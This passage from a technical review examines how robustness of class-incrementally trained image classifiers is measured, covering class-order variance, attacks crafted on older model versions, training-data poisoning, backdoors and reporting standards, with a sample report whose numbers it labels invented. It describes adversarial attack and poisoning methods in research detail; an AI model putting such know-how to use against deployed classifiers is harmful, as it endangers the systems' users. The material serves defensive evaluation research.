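On CIFAR-10, class order changes the result about four to six times as much as the seed does. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the convolutional network's mean, 65.5% to 66.3%, applies only to the one class order used to compute it. The method's 0.3-point lead over Co²L, an earlier method that does store old images, is small compared with the variation between orders.

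On CIFAR-100, the convolutional network depends more on the seed. The accuracy ranges in the two columns don't overlap for either network, since the worst of the five orders beat the best of the 15 seeds. The fixed order may have been unusually hard. If it and the other five are all random, it has a one in six chance of being the hardest. The convolutional runs with different orders may instead have used a lucky seed, or the two experiments may have differed in some other setting. Aouaidjia and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not depend on the specific class order, but if the fixed order was unusually hard, order matters more than the standard deviation of 1.5 suggests.

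Their miniImageNet experiment can't settle the question, because the seed figures match those the paper reports elsewhere for the easier task-incremental setting. In the class-order results, the convolutional network scored between 20.9% and 24.4% on four orders but 14.2% on the fifth. Someone who tried only three of the five orders, chosen at random, would have had a 40% chance of missing the low score.

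The effect can be even larger when whole datasets arrive in sequence. Across four orders of five datasets, including handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs, the convolutional version's average accuracy ranged from 26.7% to 66.6%, and the transformer's from 52.1% to 67.6%.

### Why some methods hardly vary

RanPAC's results differ by only a third of a point over all 90 orders. Ahrens, Lehmann and colleagues (2023), in *Read Between the Layers*, describe the type of classifier it uses. A pre-trained network turns each image x into a feature vector φ(x), and the score of class y is

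s_y = φ(x)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ c_y

Here c_y is the sum of the feature vectors of all training images in class y, G is the sum of the products φφᵀ over all training images, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. Sums don't depend on order, so if the features stay frozen, every class order gives the same final classifier, apart from rounding. Order can still matter if the developer first adapts the network to the classes of stage 1.

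The argument also applies to robust accuracy, because identical classifiers fail on the same attacked images. The classifier's robustness is therefore the same for every class order, though it may still be low.

### Class order and robust accuracy

Lai et al. and Aouaidjia et al. measured only standard accuracy, so their results may not carry over to models that keep learning through adversarial training. The order that EDGE considers easy could even be the harder one under attack, because it places similar classes in neighboring stages, and attacked images of a new class probably do the most harm to old classes that look like it. A hard order puts similar classes such as cats and dogs in the same stage, where the model can learn to distinguish them through adversarial training on the full data for both.

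Split-CIFAR-10 in label order has cats in stage 2 and dogs in stage 3, so in this respect it resembles an easy order. It is one of 10!/(2!)⁵ = 113,400 possible orders, and the standard deviations that Mi and colleagues report do not cover the others. The order also affects R-BWT through its starting values, because a model will usually be less robust from the beginning on a stage that pairs cats with dogs than on one that pairs cats with trucks.

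A first test would be to train the same defended method on EDGE's easy and hard orders, with several seeds for each, and attack all the final models.

### Dividing up the runs

Suppose a tester trains on a different random orders with b seeds each. If σ_o is the standard deviation between orders and σ_s the standard deviation between seeds, the standard error of the overall mean is

SE = √(σ_o²/a + σ_s²/(ab))

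More seeds reduce only the second term. With the convolutional network's values on CIFAR-10, σ_o = 2.6 and σ_s = 0.7, fifteen runs give:

| Orders | Seeds per order | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.7 |

Using a new class order for every run gives the most precise mean, but the tester then can't separate the effect of the order from that of the seed. Repeating two or three of the orders with a second seed gives a rough estimate of the training noise with little extra computation. If seeds matter more than orders, as they seem to for the same network on CIFAR-100, the choice matters less, but spreading the runs over more orders still does no harm.

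The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. Three runs are enough to show a gap of 33 points. If the true gain and the spreads are as measured, an 80% chance of confirming the 0.54-point gain from Mi and colleagues' additions would require about twelve unpaired runs of each method. Those runs would cover only one class order. On the graphics card they used, an epoch of ER with adversarial training took about six minutes. With 50 epochs per stage and five stages, one run takes roughly 25 hours, so the 24 runs would take about 25 days on one card. Pairing the runs could considerably reduce the number needed.

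To find the worst case, testing a hard class order built from class similarity is a better use of time than testing dozens of random ones. Its result should be left out of the average, because only random orders can estimate average performance without bias.

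## Which attackers does a test of the final model miss?

The usual test gives the attacker the final model's weights and lets them alter test images. Attackers can also target the older versions of the model that each stage of incremental training leaves behind, which may still be running on customers' devices, or tamper with the new training data that each stage brings in.

### An attacker who holds an earlier version

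Suppose that a company sells cameras with the stage-1 model inside and later runs the stage-10 model on its own servers. An attacker can extract the old model from a camera, use it to compute harmful changes to images, and send the altered images to the server. Kim and Lee call this a stage-transferred attack and measure it by its attack success rate:

ASR(a → T) = N(right before, wrong after) / N(right before)

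N is a number of test images. "Before" and "after" refer to the final model's predictions on the original image and on the version altered using the stage-a model. The images come from the classes of stages 1 to a, the only classes the stage-a model has learned. The rate includes only images that the final model classified correctly before they were altered, so it excludes errors caused by forgetting.

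The table gives attack success rates in percent against undefended final Split-CIFAR-100 models, with a budget of 8/255. The column headings name the attack and the model version the attacker used.

| Method | PGD, stage 1 | PGD, stage 9 | PGD, final | AutoAttack, stage 1 | AutoAttack, stage 9 | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 70.2 | 85.7 | 89.1 | 64.8 | 66.3 | 92.8 |
| GDumb | 70.6 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 11.0 | 72.7 | 96.8 |
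| ER-ACE | 84.0 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 44.3 | 48.7 | 86.2 |
| ER-AML | 73.6 | 73.7 | 78.3 | 27.3 | 37.5 | 83.5 |

An attacker with iCaRL's first version, which was trained on only ten of the hundred classes, can make the final model misclassify 70% of the images it would otherwise get right. An attacker with the final model succeeds on 89%. The comparison would be fairer if both figures used the same images, because the first covers ten classes and the second covers all hundred. Kim and Lee also don't report how often random changes of the same size cause errors, so some of the successes with the first version may not depend on its weights.

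Someone who has the final model can also try every image made with an older version, so a perfect test of the final model would cover this attacker too, but real tests are less thorough. Against GDumb's final model, PGD succeeded more often with images made using the stage 9 model than with images made using the final model itself. Against ER-ACE, it succeeded slightly more often with images from stage 1. The rates may differ because the sets of images differed, but PGD may also have missed errors in the direct test, since Kim and Lee's step sizes were small. Adding the transferred images to the direct test, and combining the results image by image, would catch some of these errors with little extra work.

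The direct test can't show how much a developer gains by keeping the final weights secret. For these undefended models, the PGD results suggest that secrecy helps little if an old version is in circulation.

AutoAttack is stronger than PGD against the final model, but weaker when the attack images are crafted on older versions. Its success rate is only 11% with images from GDumb's first stage. This is probably because AutoAttack, unlike PGD, stops at the first change that fools the old model. The resulting image may lie just across the old model's boundary, so a small shift of that boundary makes it harmless again. Testing with AutoAttack alone would therefore underestimate the danger from old versions.

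The results on Split-MNIST are also much less alarming. Attacks from the first stage succeeded on less than 9% of the images for GDumb, ER-ACE and ER-AML. The rate for iCaRL was 77.4%, but FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack all produced exactly that figure. Three such different attacks should not agree to a tenth of a percentage point, so the figure may be due to how the test handled iCaRL.

### Why old attacks can still work

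The first of Kim and Lee's two explanations is that successive versions of the model resemble each other. On Split-MNIST, they compared each earlier model with the final one by the direction of their weights and the features they compute for first-stage images. The more similar the two models were, the closer the transferred attack's success rate came to that of the direct attack.

This correlation is hard to interpret because later versions are more similar to the final model and are also tested on more classes. GDumb complicates the interpretation further because its versions do not inherit weights from one another, yet PGD from its first stage succeeds on Split-CIFAR-100 as often as it does for iCaRL. Similar training data may be enough to make the attack transfer.

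Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why attacks transfer better to later models than to earlier ones. PGD examples made on iCaRL's fourth Split-MNIST model fooled the fifth 94.1% of the time, but those made on the fifth fooled the fourth only 84.3% of the time. For GDumb, the figures were 10.9% and 4.7%. Kim and Lee's second explanation is that the loss becomes steeper from stage to stage, so the same change to an input does more damage to a later model. The number of classes may also contribute, since the fifth model has ten possible answers and the fourth has only eight.

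Adversarial training made transferred attacks less successful but did not stop them. Kim and Lee tested TABA, FLAIR and a version of FLAIR with heavier image augmentation on Split-CIFAR-100, and FGSM attacks from stage 9 still succeeded nearly 50% of the time. Direct attacks on comparable models do not succeed much more often. On the same benchmark, PGD succeeded on 53 to 62% of the images that Mi and colleagues' adversarially trained ER models classified correctly.

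*Evasion Attacks in Continual Learning* (Bunzel and Schwarte, 2025) reports similar persistence on CIFAR-10, where FGSM and PGD examples made during training largely kept their effect through later stages. Their success depended on how much the new classes resembled the old ones, which is a reason to repeat transfer tests with several class orders. Adversarial training improved robustness by about 30% on average, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images and may have overfitted to the attacks used in training.

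### When old attacks fail

*Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* seems to contradict these findings. It reports that existing adversarial examples often stop working as the model learns new classes, and that just 30 new classes can greatly reduce their success. It proposes a method, SAE, for making examples that keep working longer.

The two sets of experiments have a good deal in common. Both use Split-CIFAR-100 and networks of the ResNet type, and both include iCaRL. The attacks are what differ most:

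| | Kim and Lee | SAE experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Any wrong answer | One chosen wrong answer |
| Change to the image | Computed for each image | One pattern for all images |
| Budget | 8/255 | 32/255 |
| Images counted | Those the final model got right | All test images |
| Models attacked | The final one | All ten versions, averaged |

A targeted attack tries to make the classifier give an answer the attacker has chosen. Against iCaRL, the targeted attack MIFGSM, which takes repeated FGSM-like steps with momentum, succeeded 17.9% of the time on average. Kim and Lee's untargeted PGD attacks, made using the nine earlier versions of iCaRL, succeeded 70 to 86% of the time with a quarter of MIFGSM's budget. Neither the data nor MIFGSM's larger budget can explain that difference.

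The attacker's goal probably explains most of the difference between the two findings. If an attacker wants the updated model to label a photograph of an apple "bicycle" and it answers "rabbit", the attack would count as a success for Kim and Lee but as a failure in the SAE experiments, so the two findings are compatible. The SAE paper observes that most old examples either lead to some other wrong class or turn into harmless noise. It leaves out untargeted attacks because a sufficient change can mislead incremental models anyway.

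The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from using a single pattern for every image, which is harder than tailoring the change to each one. Counting all the errors that the SAE patterns cause, as well as the answers that match the target, would help settle this.

Forgetting a class also protects a model against attacks that target it, because the model rarely predicts that class even when it should. The targets all came from the first ten classes. For plain fine-tuning with no countermeasure, SAE's average success rate on CIFAR-100 was only 9.4%. The average covers ten versions of the model, including the first, which the attacker holds. An attack that nearly always worked on the first version and never on the later ones would average just under 10%.

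SAE assumes an attacker who has the first version of the model, the names of all the classes, including future ones, and some public images. It uses CLIP to make the pattern resemble the target class in general, not just as the first model represents it. Averaged over nine incremental methods and ten targets, SAE succeeded 50.1% of the time on CIFAR-100, compared with 21.6% for MIFGSM. On ImageNet-100, the figures were 29.7% and 20.8%. Excluding results on the first version lowers SAE's average over both datasets from 39.9% to 35.5%, and the lower figure is the better measure of how long the examples keep working.

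Success also varies widely with the target. In a breakdown covering five of the methods, SAE averaged 87% for "bicycle" and 18% for "cloud". According to the accompanying text, the average is above 50% for every target, but the published figures are below 50% for five of the ten. The tests of smaller budgets and of defences all used "skyscraper", one of the easiest targets. SAE still succeeded 54% of the time with that target on a budget of 16/255. Adversarial training lowered SAE's success against iCaRL from 71% to 41%, but it also lowered the model's standard accuracy from 75% to 62%.

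The right kind of attack for a test depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to get a prohibited image past a filter succeeds if the filter gives it almost any harmless label, so untargeted attacks are the better guide. Someone who wants a face recognition system to identify them as a particular employee needs a targeted attack.

### An attacker who alters the training data

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to damage the resulting model. Most research on poisoning incremental models is about attacks that make them forget. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) instead ask whether an attacker can stop a model from learning something new. They use the term "catastrophic learning" for blocked learning combined with increased forgetting.

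The attacker might be an employee, an intruder on the database server or a contractor who runs the training. This person controls the data of one stage, the poisoned stage, and wants to harm a victim stage, which may be the same one or a later one. The attacker knows that the model learns incrementally, and also knows the data of at least one stage and a label from another. Four of the six attacks also require the model and its training method, or a good approximation of them.

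Kluss and Bunzel measure the harm by forgetting and by accuracy on the victim stage's unaltered test images, comparing both with runs on clean data. They report 4,480 simulations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the rows of their table add up to 4,500. Half of these are the clean runs, and each comparison is between ten attacked runs and ten clean ones. They tested iCaRL, ER-ACE and dynamically expandable representation (DER), which adds a new feature extractor at each stage. This DER is unrelated to the one that Mi and colleagues tested.

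The CIFAR-10 results depend on what the attacker alters and when:

| Alteration | Poisoned stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The one before the victim | Accuracy on the victim stage falls for nearly all classes, by up to 40 points with DER |
| Wrong images | The one before the victim | Accuracy changes little with DER and falls in some cases with the others; forgetting reaches about 25% |
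| Small changes to images | The victim stage itself | Accuracy on the victim stage falls close to zero in most cases |
| Small changes to images | The one before the victim | Mixed results, including a gain of more than 20 points |

On MNIST, where iCaRL was the only method tested, wrong labels lowered accuracy on the victim stage by up to 62 points, and wrong images lowered it by up to 60.

These results show that poisoning one stage can prevent a model from learning a later one, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker can do this unnoticed. The attacks that reliably harmed a later stage replaced all the labels or images of the poisoned stage, which anyone would notice by looking at a few examples. The subtler attacks altered fewer than half of the images, but they worked reliably only on the stage that contained the altered data. When they targeted the next stage, accuracy on the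 poisoned stage fell by as much as 70 points in one of the two variants, so a test on clean images would have exposed them.

Each stage in these experiments also consisted of a single class, so the attacker controlled everything the model learned about that class at that stage. Kluss and Bunzel used one class order and had no time to test others.

### Why poisoning needs its own measure

Robust accuracy describes how one model responds to altered inputs. Poisoning changes the model, and its victims can be ordinary users with unaltered images. The relevant comparison is therefore between two models on the same images:

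D(i,j) = a_clean(i,j) − a_poisoned(i,j)

where a(i,j) is an entry of the accuracy matrix for unaltered images, once with clean training data and once with poisoned data. A low robust accuracy on stage j can't reveal poisoning, because a hard class or ordinary forgetting would look the same.

Forgetting measures can also miss the damage, because a model that never learned a class has little accuracy on it to lose. Testers can see the damage in the accuracy measured right after training on that class, but only if they know roughly what that accuracy should have been.

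*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the damage can spread under a much weaker attacker. This attacker sees the data of only one stage, has no access to the model and knows nothing about the other stages. The attacker applies an ordinary distortion, such as blur, to the training images. In the version below, the attacker distorts only one of the two classes in stage 3 of Split-CIFAR-10, so the model may learn to tell the classes apart by the distortion instead of by what the images show. The figures are final standard accuracies in percent.

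| Training | Stage 3 data | Stages 1–2 | Stage 3 | Stages 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Clean | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| Joint | Poisoned | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 |
| LwF | Clean | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 |
| LwF | Poisoned | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 |
| EWC | Clean | 11.6 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| EWC | Poisoned | 3.7 | 16.7 | 24.9 |

Joint training confines the damage to the poisoned stage because clean images of the other classes are present throughout. With LwF, the classes learned before stage 3 lose 18.5 points and those learned afterwards lose 13.7, both more than the poisoned stage loses.

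A developer could easily overlook this attack because validation images usually come from the same delivery as the training images and so contain the same distortion. Pawlak and colleagues found that accuracy on these validation images looked reasonable, while accuracy on clean images was much lower. Checking for poisoning therefore requires test images from a source that the supplier of the training data doesn't control.

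The attack is much less effective if the attacker distorts 80% of the images in the affected class instead of all of them. It also works less well against methods with a rehearsal buffer, because the clean old images in the buffer make training more like joint training. But the results of Kluss and Bunzel suggest that rehearsal does not protect against attacks in general, since iCaRL and ER-ACE both replay stored images.

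Pawlak and colleagues also propose a detector that flags a stage if training on it changes the network's internal activations unusually strongly. It caught 80% of the attacks that distorted every class in a stage and 60% of those that distorted half of the classes. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% for the first kind of attack and 86.2% for the second, but only 8% of the stages in the test were poisoned, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 92% of the time. The published figures imply that about half of the alarms were false for the first kind of attack and more than two thirds for the second.

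Backdoors are even harder to find with standard or robust accuracy. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to misclassify any image that contains a certain pattern and to behave normally on all others. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (Umer and Polikar, 2021) shows that, on variants of MNIST, adding a nearly invisible pattern to 1% of the training data could make a model fail on an earlier stage of the attacker's choice. The failure appears only on test images that carry the pattern, so the attack's success rate has to be measured separately on such images.

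Later training can weaken a backdoor, much as it weakens targeted adversarial examples. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that existing backdoors lost their effect as the model learned new data, but two attacks designed to last remained effective and evaded existing detectors. A developer who finds that one backdoor has faded can't assume that others will fade too.

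How often the attacker poisons the training data also matters. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attackers who poison a fixed number of stages from those who poison a number that grows in proportion to the length of training. Kluss and Bunzel altered one stage per run, as did Pawlak and colleagues, so their results provide little evidence about a supplier who tampers with every delivery.

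### Natural corruptions

Researchers have also occasionally tested incremental models on images with corruptions that were not designed to fool the model. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-100-C, which adds simulated noise, blur, weather and digital distortions to the CIFAR-100 test set at five levels of severity.

An early test in *PASS++* (2024) used 15 kinds of corruption at the mildest level. Even at that level, Gaussian noise reduced the average accuracy of DER, the expanding method that Kluss and Bunzel attacked, from 66.73% on clean images to 47.79%. Brightness changes, snow and fog reduced it less.

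More recent tests cover stronger corruptions. *LCA* (Tran, Vargas and Than, 2026) tested a pre-trained vision transformer on 19 kinds of corruption at all five severity levels. A training loss that realigns the classifier with the updated features raised mean accuracy by just over 2 points. *Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning* (Kundargi, Thopalli and Gokhale, 2026) tested iCaRL on images corrupted by contrast changes, frost and JPEG compression. Its method, which first trains on new classes that resemble what the model already knows, often preserved 3 to 5% more accuracy at mild and moderate levels, but the advantage almost disappeared at the highest level.

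These experiments compare incremental methods with one another, not with a jointly trained model. They show that incremental models lose accuracy on corrupted images, but not whether learning in stages makes that loss larger.

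## What must a report contain so that results can be compared?

Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, used 20 seeds per experiment, far more than most work in this field, but their results are still hard to interpret. They trained undefended models on MNIST digits in all three settings and attacked them with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. They concluded that an attacker can make a model misclassify any class, and that older classes are easier to attack than recent ones.

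The table gives some of their results for untargeted attacks, in percent.

| Setting and method | No attack | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental, EWC | 98.5 | 23.6 | 63.1 | 98.5 |
| Task-incremental, online EWC | 98.2 | 18.9 | 59.3 | 98.6 |
| Domain-incremental, EWC | 78.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | – |
| Class-incremental, iCaRL | 90.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

Khan and colleagues' captions describe the attack columns as reductions in accuracy. If that is right, FGSM did not reduce EWC's accuracy in the domain-incremental setting, and CW reduced iCaRL's by only 0.1 points, which contradicts their conclusion. CW would also have reduced online EWC's accuracy by 98.6 points, although it was only 98.2% before the attack.

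If the columns instead show the accuracy that remained, these three results make sense, as does iCaRL's 10.0% under targeted CW attacks. A perfect targeted attack on ten classes would leave about 10% accuracy, because one image in ten already belongs to the target class. But that reading would also mean that untargeted CW had no effect on any model in the task-incremental setting, and that single-step FGSM did more damage than PGD in every row of all three tables, which is a warning sign that an attack was badly configured.

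The figures in the domain-incremental and class-incremental tables make more sense as remaining accuracies than as reductions in accuracy. Neither reading fits the whole task-incremental table, though it would make more sense if only its untargeted CW column contained reductions. The conclusion about older classes also depends on which reading is correct. Figures of 30 for an old class and 60 for a new one would mean that the old class is more vulnerable if they are accuracies, but less vulnerable if they are reductions.

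Khan and colleagues also don't give the perturbation budget or the number of steps. They report 20 runs in the tables but ten in the plot descriptions. They describe the domain-incremental data as Permuted MNIST in one place and as two stages of five digits in another. Publishing the model's answer for every attacked image would fix these problems, which more seeds can't do.

### A method that lost its advantage in another laboratory

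Even clearly labelled figures can be hard to reproduce. Cho and colleagues wanted to compare FLAIR with TABA, which blends old and new training images near the boundary between them. They found no public code for TABA, so they wrote their own version and warned that its results might differ from the published ones, even though both groups used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and 2,000 stored images.

| Method | Standard, Bai and colleagues | AutoAttack, Bai and colleagues | Standard, Cho and colleagues | AutoAttack, Cho and colleagues |
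|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained iCaRL | 60.36 | 16.71 | 57.78 | 25.87 |
| TABA, blending in about equal parts | 65.97 | 19.74 | 40.48 | 18.45 |
| TABA, blending switched off | – | – | 59.94 | 24.18 |

TABA improved on iCaRL by 3 points under AutoAttack in the original experiments but was 7 points worse in the reimplementation. The two differ most in their blending. Bai and colleagues found that restricting the blend to nearly equal parts raised standard accuracy from 59.61% to 65.97% and AutoAttack accuracy from 15.87% to 19.74%. Cho and colleagues got their best results with a blending weight of zero, which leaves the new image unchanged.

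The two groups' results for iCaRL also differ, by 9 points under AutoAttack. This gap is three times the gain that Bai and colleagues reported for TABA, so a mistake in reimplementing the blending can't be its only cause. Bai and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps and Cho and colleagues with ten. Bai and colleagues also used a fixed class order but didn't report the order or the number of epochs.

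Bai and colleagues' iCaRL model had 36.83% accuracy under seven-step PGD, 20 points more than under AutoAttack. In the other laboratory, the difference between 20-step PGD and AutoAttack was only 1.4 points. The seven-step attack may have been too weak, or Bai and colleagues' model may have had misleading gradients. Anyone with the original weights could find out by running 20-step PGD on them.

### The same method with different settings

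Mi et al. and Cho et al. both tested ER with plain adversarial training on Split-CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They used different buffer sizes, so none of their results can be compared directly.

| Stored images | Tested by | Standard (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Mi and colleagues | 28.18 | 17.86 | 16.94 |
| 500 | Cho and colleagues | 32.77 | 17.99 | 17.71 |
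| 2,000 | Cho and colleagues | 52.03 | 24.23 | 23.85 |
| 5,120 | Mi and colleagues | 61.88 | 27.28 | 26.69 |

Mi and colleagues tested different buffer sizes from Cho and colleagues, so comparing their results requires interpolation. If we assume that accuracy rises by the same amount each time the buffer doubles, interpolating from Mi and colleagues' results gives 52.1% standard accuracy and 23.9% AutoAttack accuracy for 2,000 images, almost exactly what Cho and colleagues measured. For 500 images, the same rule gives 37.7% and 19.7%, which is 5 and 2 points too high. Without a buffer size in common, a reader can't tell whether the rule is wrong or the two set-ups differ.

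For DER++, the set-ups clearly differ. With adversarial training and only 200 stored images, Mi and colleagues' model reached 45.43% standard accuracy. Cho and colleagues' model had ten times as many stored images and reached 27.75%. A larger buffer should not lower accuracy by 18 points, so something else must explain the gap, perhaps the learning rate or the weights of the loss terms.

The two groups' own methods cannot be ranked because they were tested with different buffer sizes. FLAIR reached 27.65% under AutoAttack with 2,000 stored images, while Mi and colleagues' additions to ER reached 30.49% with 5,120 and 18.16% with 200.

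Training time can also differ within a single comparison. In their preprint, Mi and colleagues list 50 epochs per stage for ER with adversarial training, 20 for ASER (which selects stored images by their estimated usefulness), and 10 for X-DER. They attribute X-DER's low robust accuracy to its masking, which they say limits how much the model can learn. Training X-DER for a fifth as many epochs as ER could also limit its learning.

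### Averaging over images or over stages

An average can also mean different things in two columns of the same table. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Cho and colleagues report that plain adversarial training without a buffer reaches 10.72% accuracy under PGD and 6.45% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the same method scores 16.30% and 16.27%. AutoAttack could be more effective on house numbers, but another explanation is more likely.

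CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in each class, but SVHN has 5,099 images of ones and only 1,595 of nines. If the digits arrive in numerical order, the last of the five stages contains eights and nines, which make up 12.5% of the 26,032 test images. If a model recognises only these two digits, its average accuracy over the stages is a fifth of its last-stage accuracy, but its average over all test images is only an eighth. Converting the PGD figure from a stage average to an image average gives 10.72 × 12.5/20 = 6.70%, which is close to the reported AutoAttack figure.

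Nine of the methods that Cho and colleagues tested on SVHN without a buffer have a standard accuracy of about 21% or less, as one would expect if they remember little beyond the last stage. For eight of these, the AutoAttack figure is between 0.59 and 0.67 times the PGD figure. Different averaging could explain this, since 12.5/20 is 0.625. It could also explain why FLAIR with 500 stored images scores higher under AutoAttack (22.45%) than under PGD (21.77%), since an average over images gives the large early stages more weight. Cho and colleagues don't state how they averaged, so this is an inference. If it is correct, the AutoAttack and PGD columns are not comparable on SVHN.

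### What existing standards cover

For jointly trained models, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) addresses many of these problems with a public leaderboard. It tests every model with AutoAttack under fixed limits on the attacker, with separate rankings for two ways of measuring the size of a change to an input and for common corruptions. Outside researchers can submit results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness. The leaderboard described in the paper has more than 120 models, and a software library provides more than 80 of them, so other researchers can attack the same weights.

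AutoAttack is still in regular use. Mi and colleagues cite *RobustBench* as their source for it, and *SHIELD* used it in 2026. But the RobustBench leaderboard ranks finished models, so its entries don't show how much old data a model could store, in what order it learned the classes, or how robust it was before the last update.

The leaderboard's usual budget is also disputed. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so strongly that even simple detectors catch almost all of them, and that the attack becomes less effective at higher resolutions. Detection does not make the models safe, because an attacker who knows about a detector can try to evade it too. The paper's argument is still a good reason to report robust accuracy at several budgets, such as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and to say whether the complete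 system includes a detector.

In *CLEVA-Compass*, Mundt, Lang and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard diagram for reporting continual learning experiments. They argue that no single list of requirements can suit every application, so researchers should show which assumptions they made. The inner part covers the set-up, such as whether the model stores old data, sees each example only once or may encounter unknown classes. The outer part lists 15 measures, including class order, stored data, training steps, computing time, forgetting and backward transfer, and researchers mark the ones they reported.

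The 15 measures do not include an attack or a perturbation budget. The closest is "openness", the proportion of test data that may be unknown, corrupted or perturbed. A mark records only that a paper reports a measure, not its value, so experiments with 200 and 5,120 stored images would get the same mark. Mundt and colleagues leave seeds and standard deviations to a separate checklist, which they recommend using alongside the compass.

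They also published a template and software for drawing the diagram, but few robustness researchers seem to use it. Neither Mi and colleagues' main paper nor Cho and colleagues' includes one. Even a paper that followed both standards could leave out the attacks on intermediate models, the outputs the attacker targeted and the training budget of the defence.

### What to report, and why

The following list fills those gaps for robustness tests of incremental models.

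| Item | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and class orders | Which of the three settings applies, and which classes belong to each stage in every order | The setting changes how hard the problem is, and the order can change which method ranks higher |
| Buffer and training budget | Stored images, saved copies of old models, epochs, batch size, learning rate and training attack | Extra storage or training can pass for a better method |
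| Attack | Budget, software version, steps, step size, random starts and attacked outputs | A weak or misdirected attack makes a model look robust |
| Test images | Number per class and stage, and whether averages weight images or stages equally | The number determines the sampling error, and the weighting can change the average by several points |
| Choice of settings | The images and attack used to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints, and how many combinations each method got | Choosing on the test images favours methods with more settings to try |
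| Joint-training reference | Standard and robust accuracy of the same network with the same defence, trained on all classes at once | It separates the cost of incremental training from the difficulty of the data |
| Accuracy matrices | Every entry, for unaltered and for attacked images | Readers can calculate any forgetting measure and see how robust each stage was at first |
| Results by class | Robust accuracy of every class when learned and at the end | An average can hide classes that the model has completely forgotten |
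| Runs and intervals | The result of every run, its seed and class order, and the meaning of any ± | Readers can check the intervals and make paired comparisons |
| Files | Code, weights after every stage and the outcome for every test image | Other researchers can run stronger attacks and correct mistakes without training again |

It can be unclear which outputs are attacked, even in the class-incremental setting. Mi and colleagues give their network outputs for all ten classes before training starts, so after stage 1 it has two trained outputs and eight untrained ones. A report should state whether the model may answer with a class it has not learned yet, and whether the attack may push it toward one.

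Choosing hyperparameters can unintentionally bias a comparison. Cho and colleagues tried the values 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 for each method's settings and reported the best results, without naming a validation set. FLAIR has two such settings, so a full grid has 25 combinations. Across four repeated runs of FLAIR without a buffer, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.34 points. If all 25 combinations were equally good and their results varied by that much, the best of 25 single runs would be about 0.7 points above the true value by luck alone, an advantage that a method with nothing to tune would not have.

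Cho and colleagues repeated the chosen combination for FLAIR with new seeds, which removes most of this luck, but they show repeated runs only for their own method. Mi and colleagues kept the settings from earlier code and papers instead of searching for new ones. This prevents tuning on the test images, but it can put a method at a disadvantage if its old settings don't suit continual learning, as was probably the case for SCORE.

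A fairer procedure is to set aside some training images for validation and give every method the same number of tuning attempts. The validation images should come only from stages the model has already seen, because a developer updating a real system has no images of future classes. Researchers should also use these images to choose checkpoints. Someone who instead picks the epoch with the best test accuracy after every stage of a ten-stage run makes ten choices that inflate the reported accuracy.

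### A sample report

All the numbers in this sample are invented. The model is a ResNet-18 that learns Split-CIFAR-10 through ER with adversarial training.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | Class-incremental, five stages of two classes, five random class orders (listed in a file) |
| Storage | 1,000 images, selected at random; no copies of old models |
| Training | 50 epochs per stage; batches of 64 new and 64 stored images; learning rate 0.1; ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 |
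| Attack | Budget 8/255; PGD with 50 steps of 2/255 and five random starts, plus AutoAttack (version stated in the code) |
| Attacked outputs | All classes learned so far; after stage 1, which has too few classes for the full AutoAttack, only its cross-entropy and Square attacks |
| Counting rule | An image is robust only if every attack fails |
| Test images | 1,000 per class, all with equal weight |
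| Choice of settings | Three learning rates compared under PGD on 500 held-out training images per class, using the first two stages of a sixth class order; last epoch of every stage kept |
| Runs | Three seeds for each class order, 15 runs in total; three runs for joint training |
| Files | Code, weights of all 75 incremental and three joint models, and the answer to every image before and after each attack |

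The main results are percentages with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 53.4 ± 3.0 | 25.2 ± 2.2 |
| Joint training | 79.0 ± 1.0 | 49.5 ± 1.5 |

Runs that share a class order are not independent, so the intervals for incremental learning are based on five averages, one per order, rather than 15 separate results. For robust accuracy, these averages are 24.1, 26.3, 22.8, 25.5 and 27.3. Their standard deviation is 1.78, which gives a half-width of 2.78 × 1.78/√5 = 2.2 points.

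The robust accuracy matrix contains averages over all 15 runs. The full report would include the same matrix for unaltered images.

| After stage | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | | | | |
| 2 | 40 | 70 | | | |
| 3 | 26 | 36 | 69 | | |
| 4 | 18 | 22 | 33 | 71 | |
| 5 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 | 66 |

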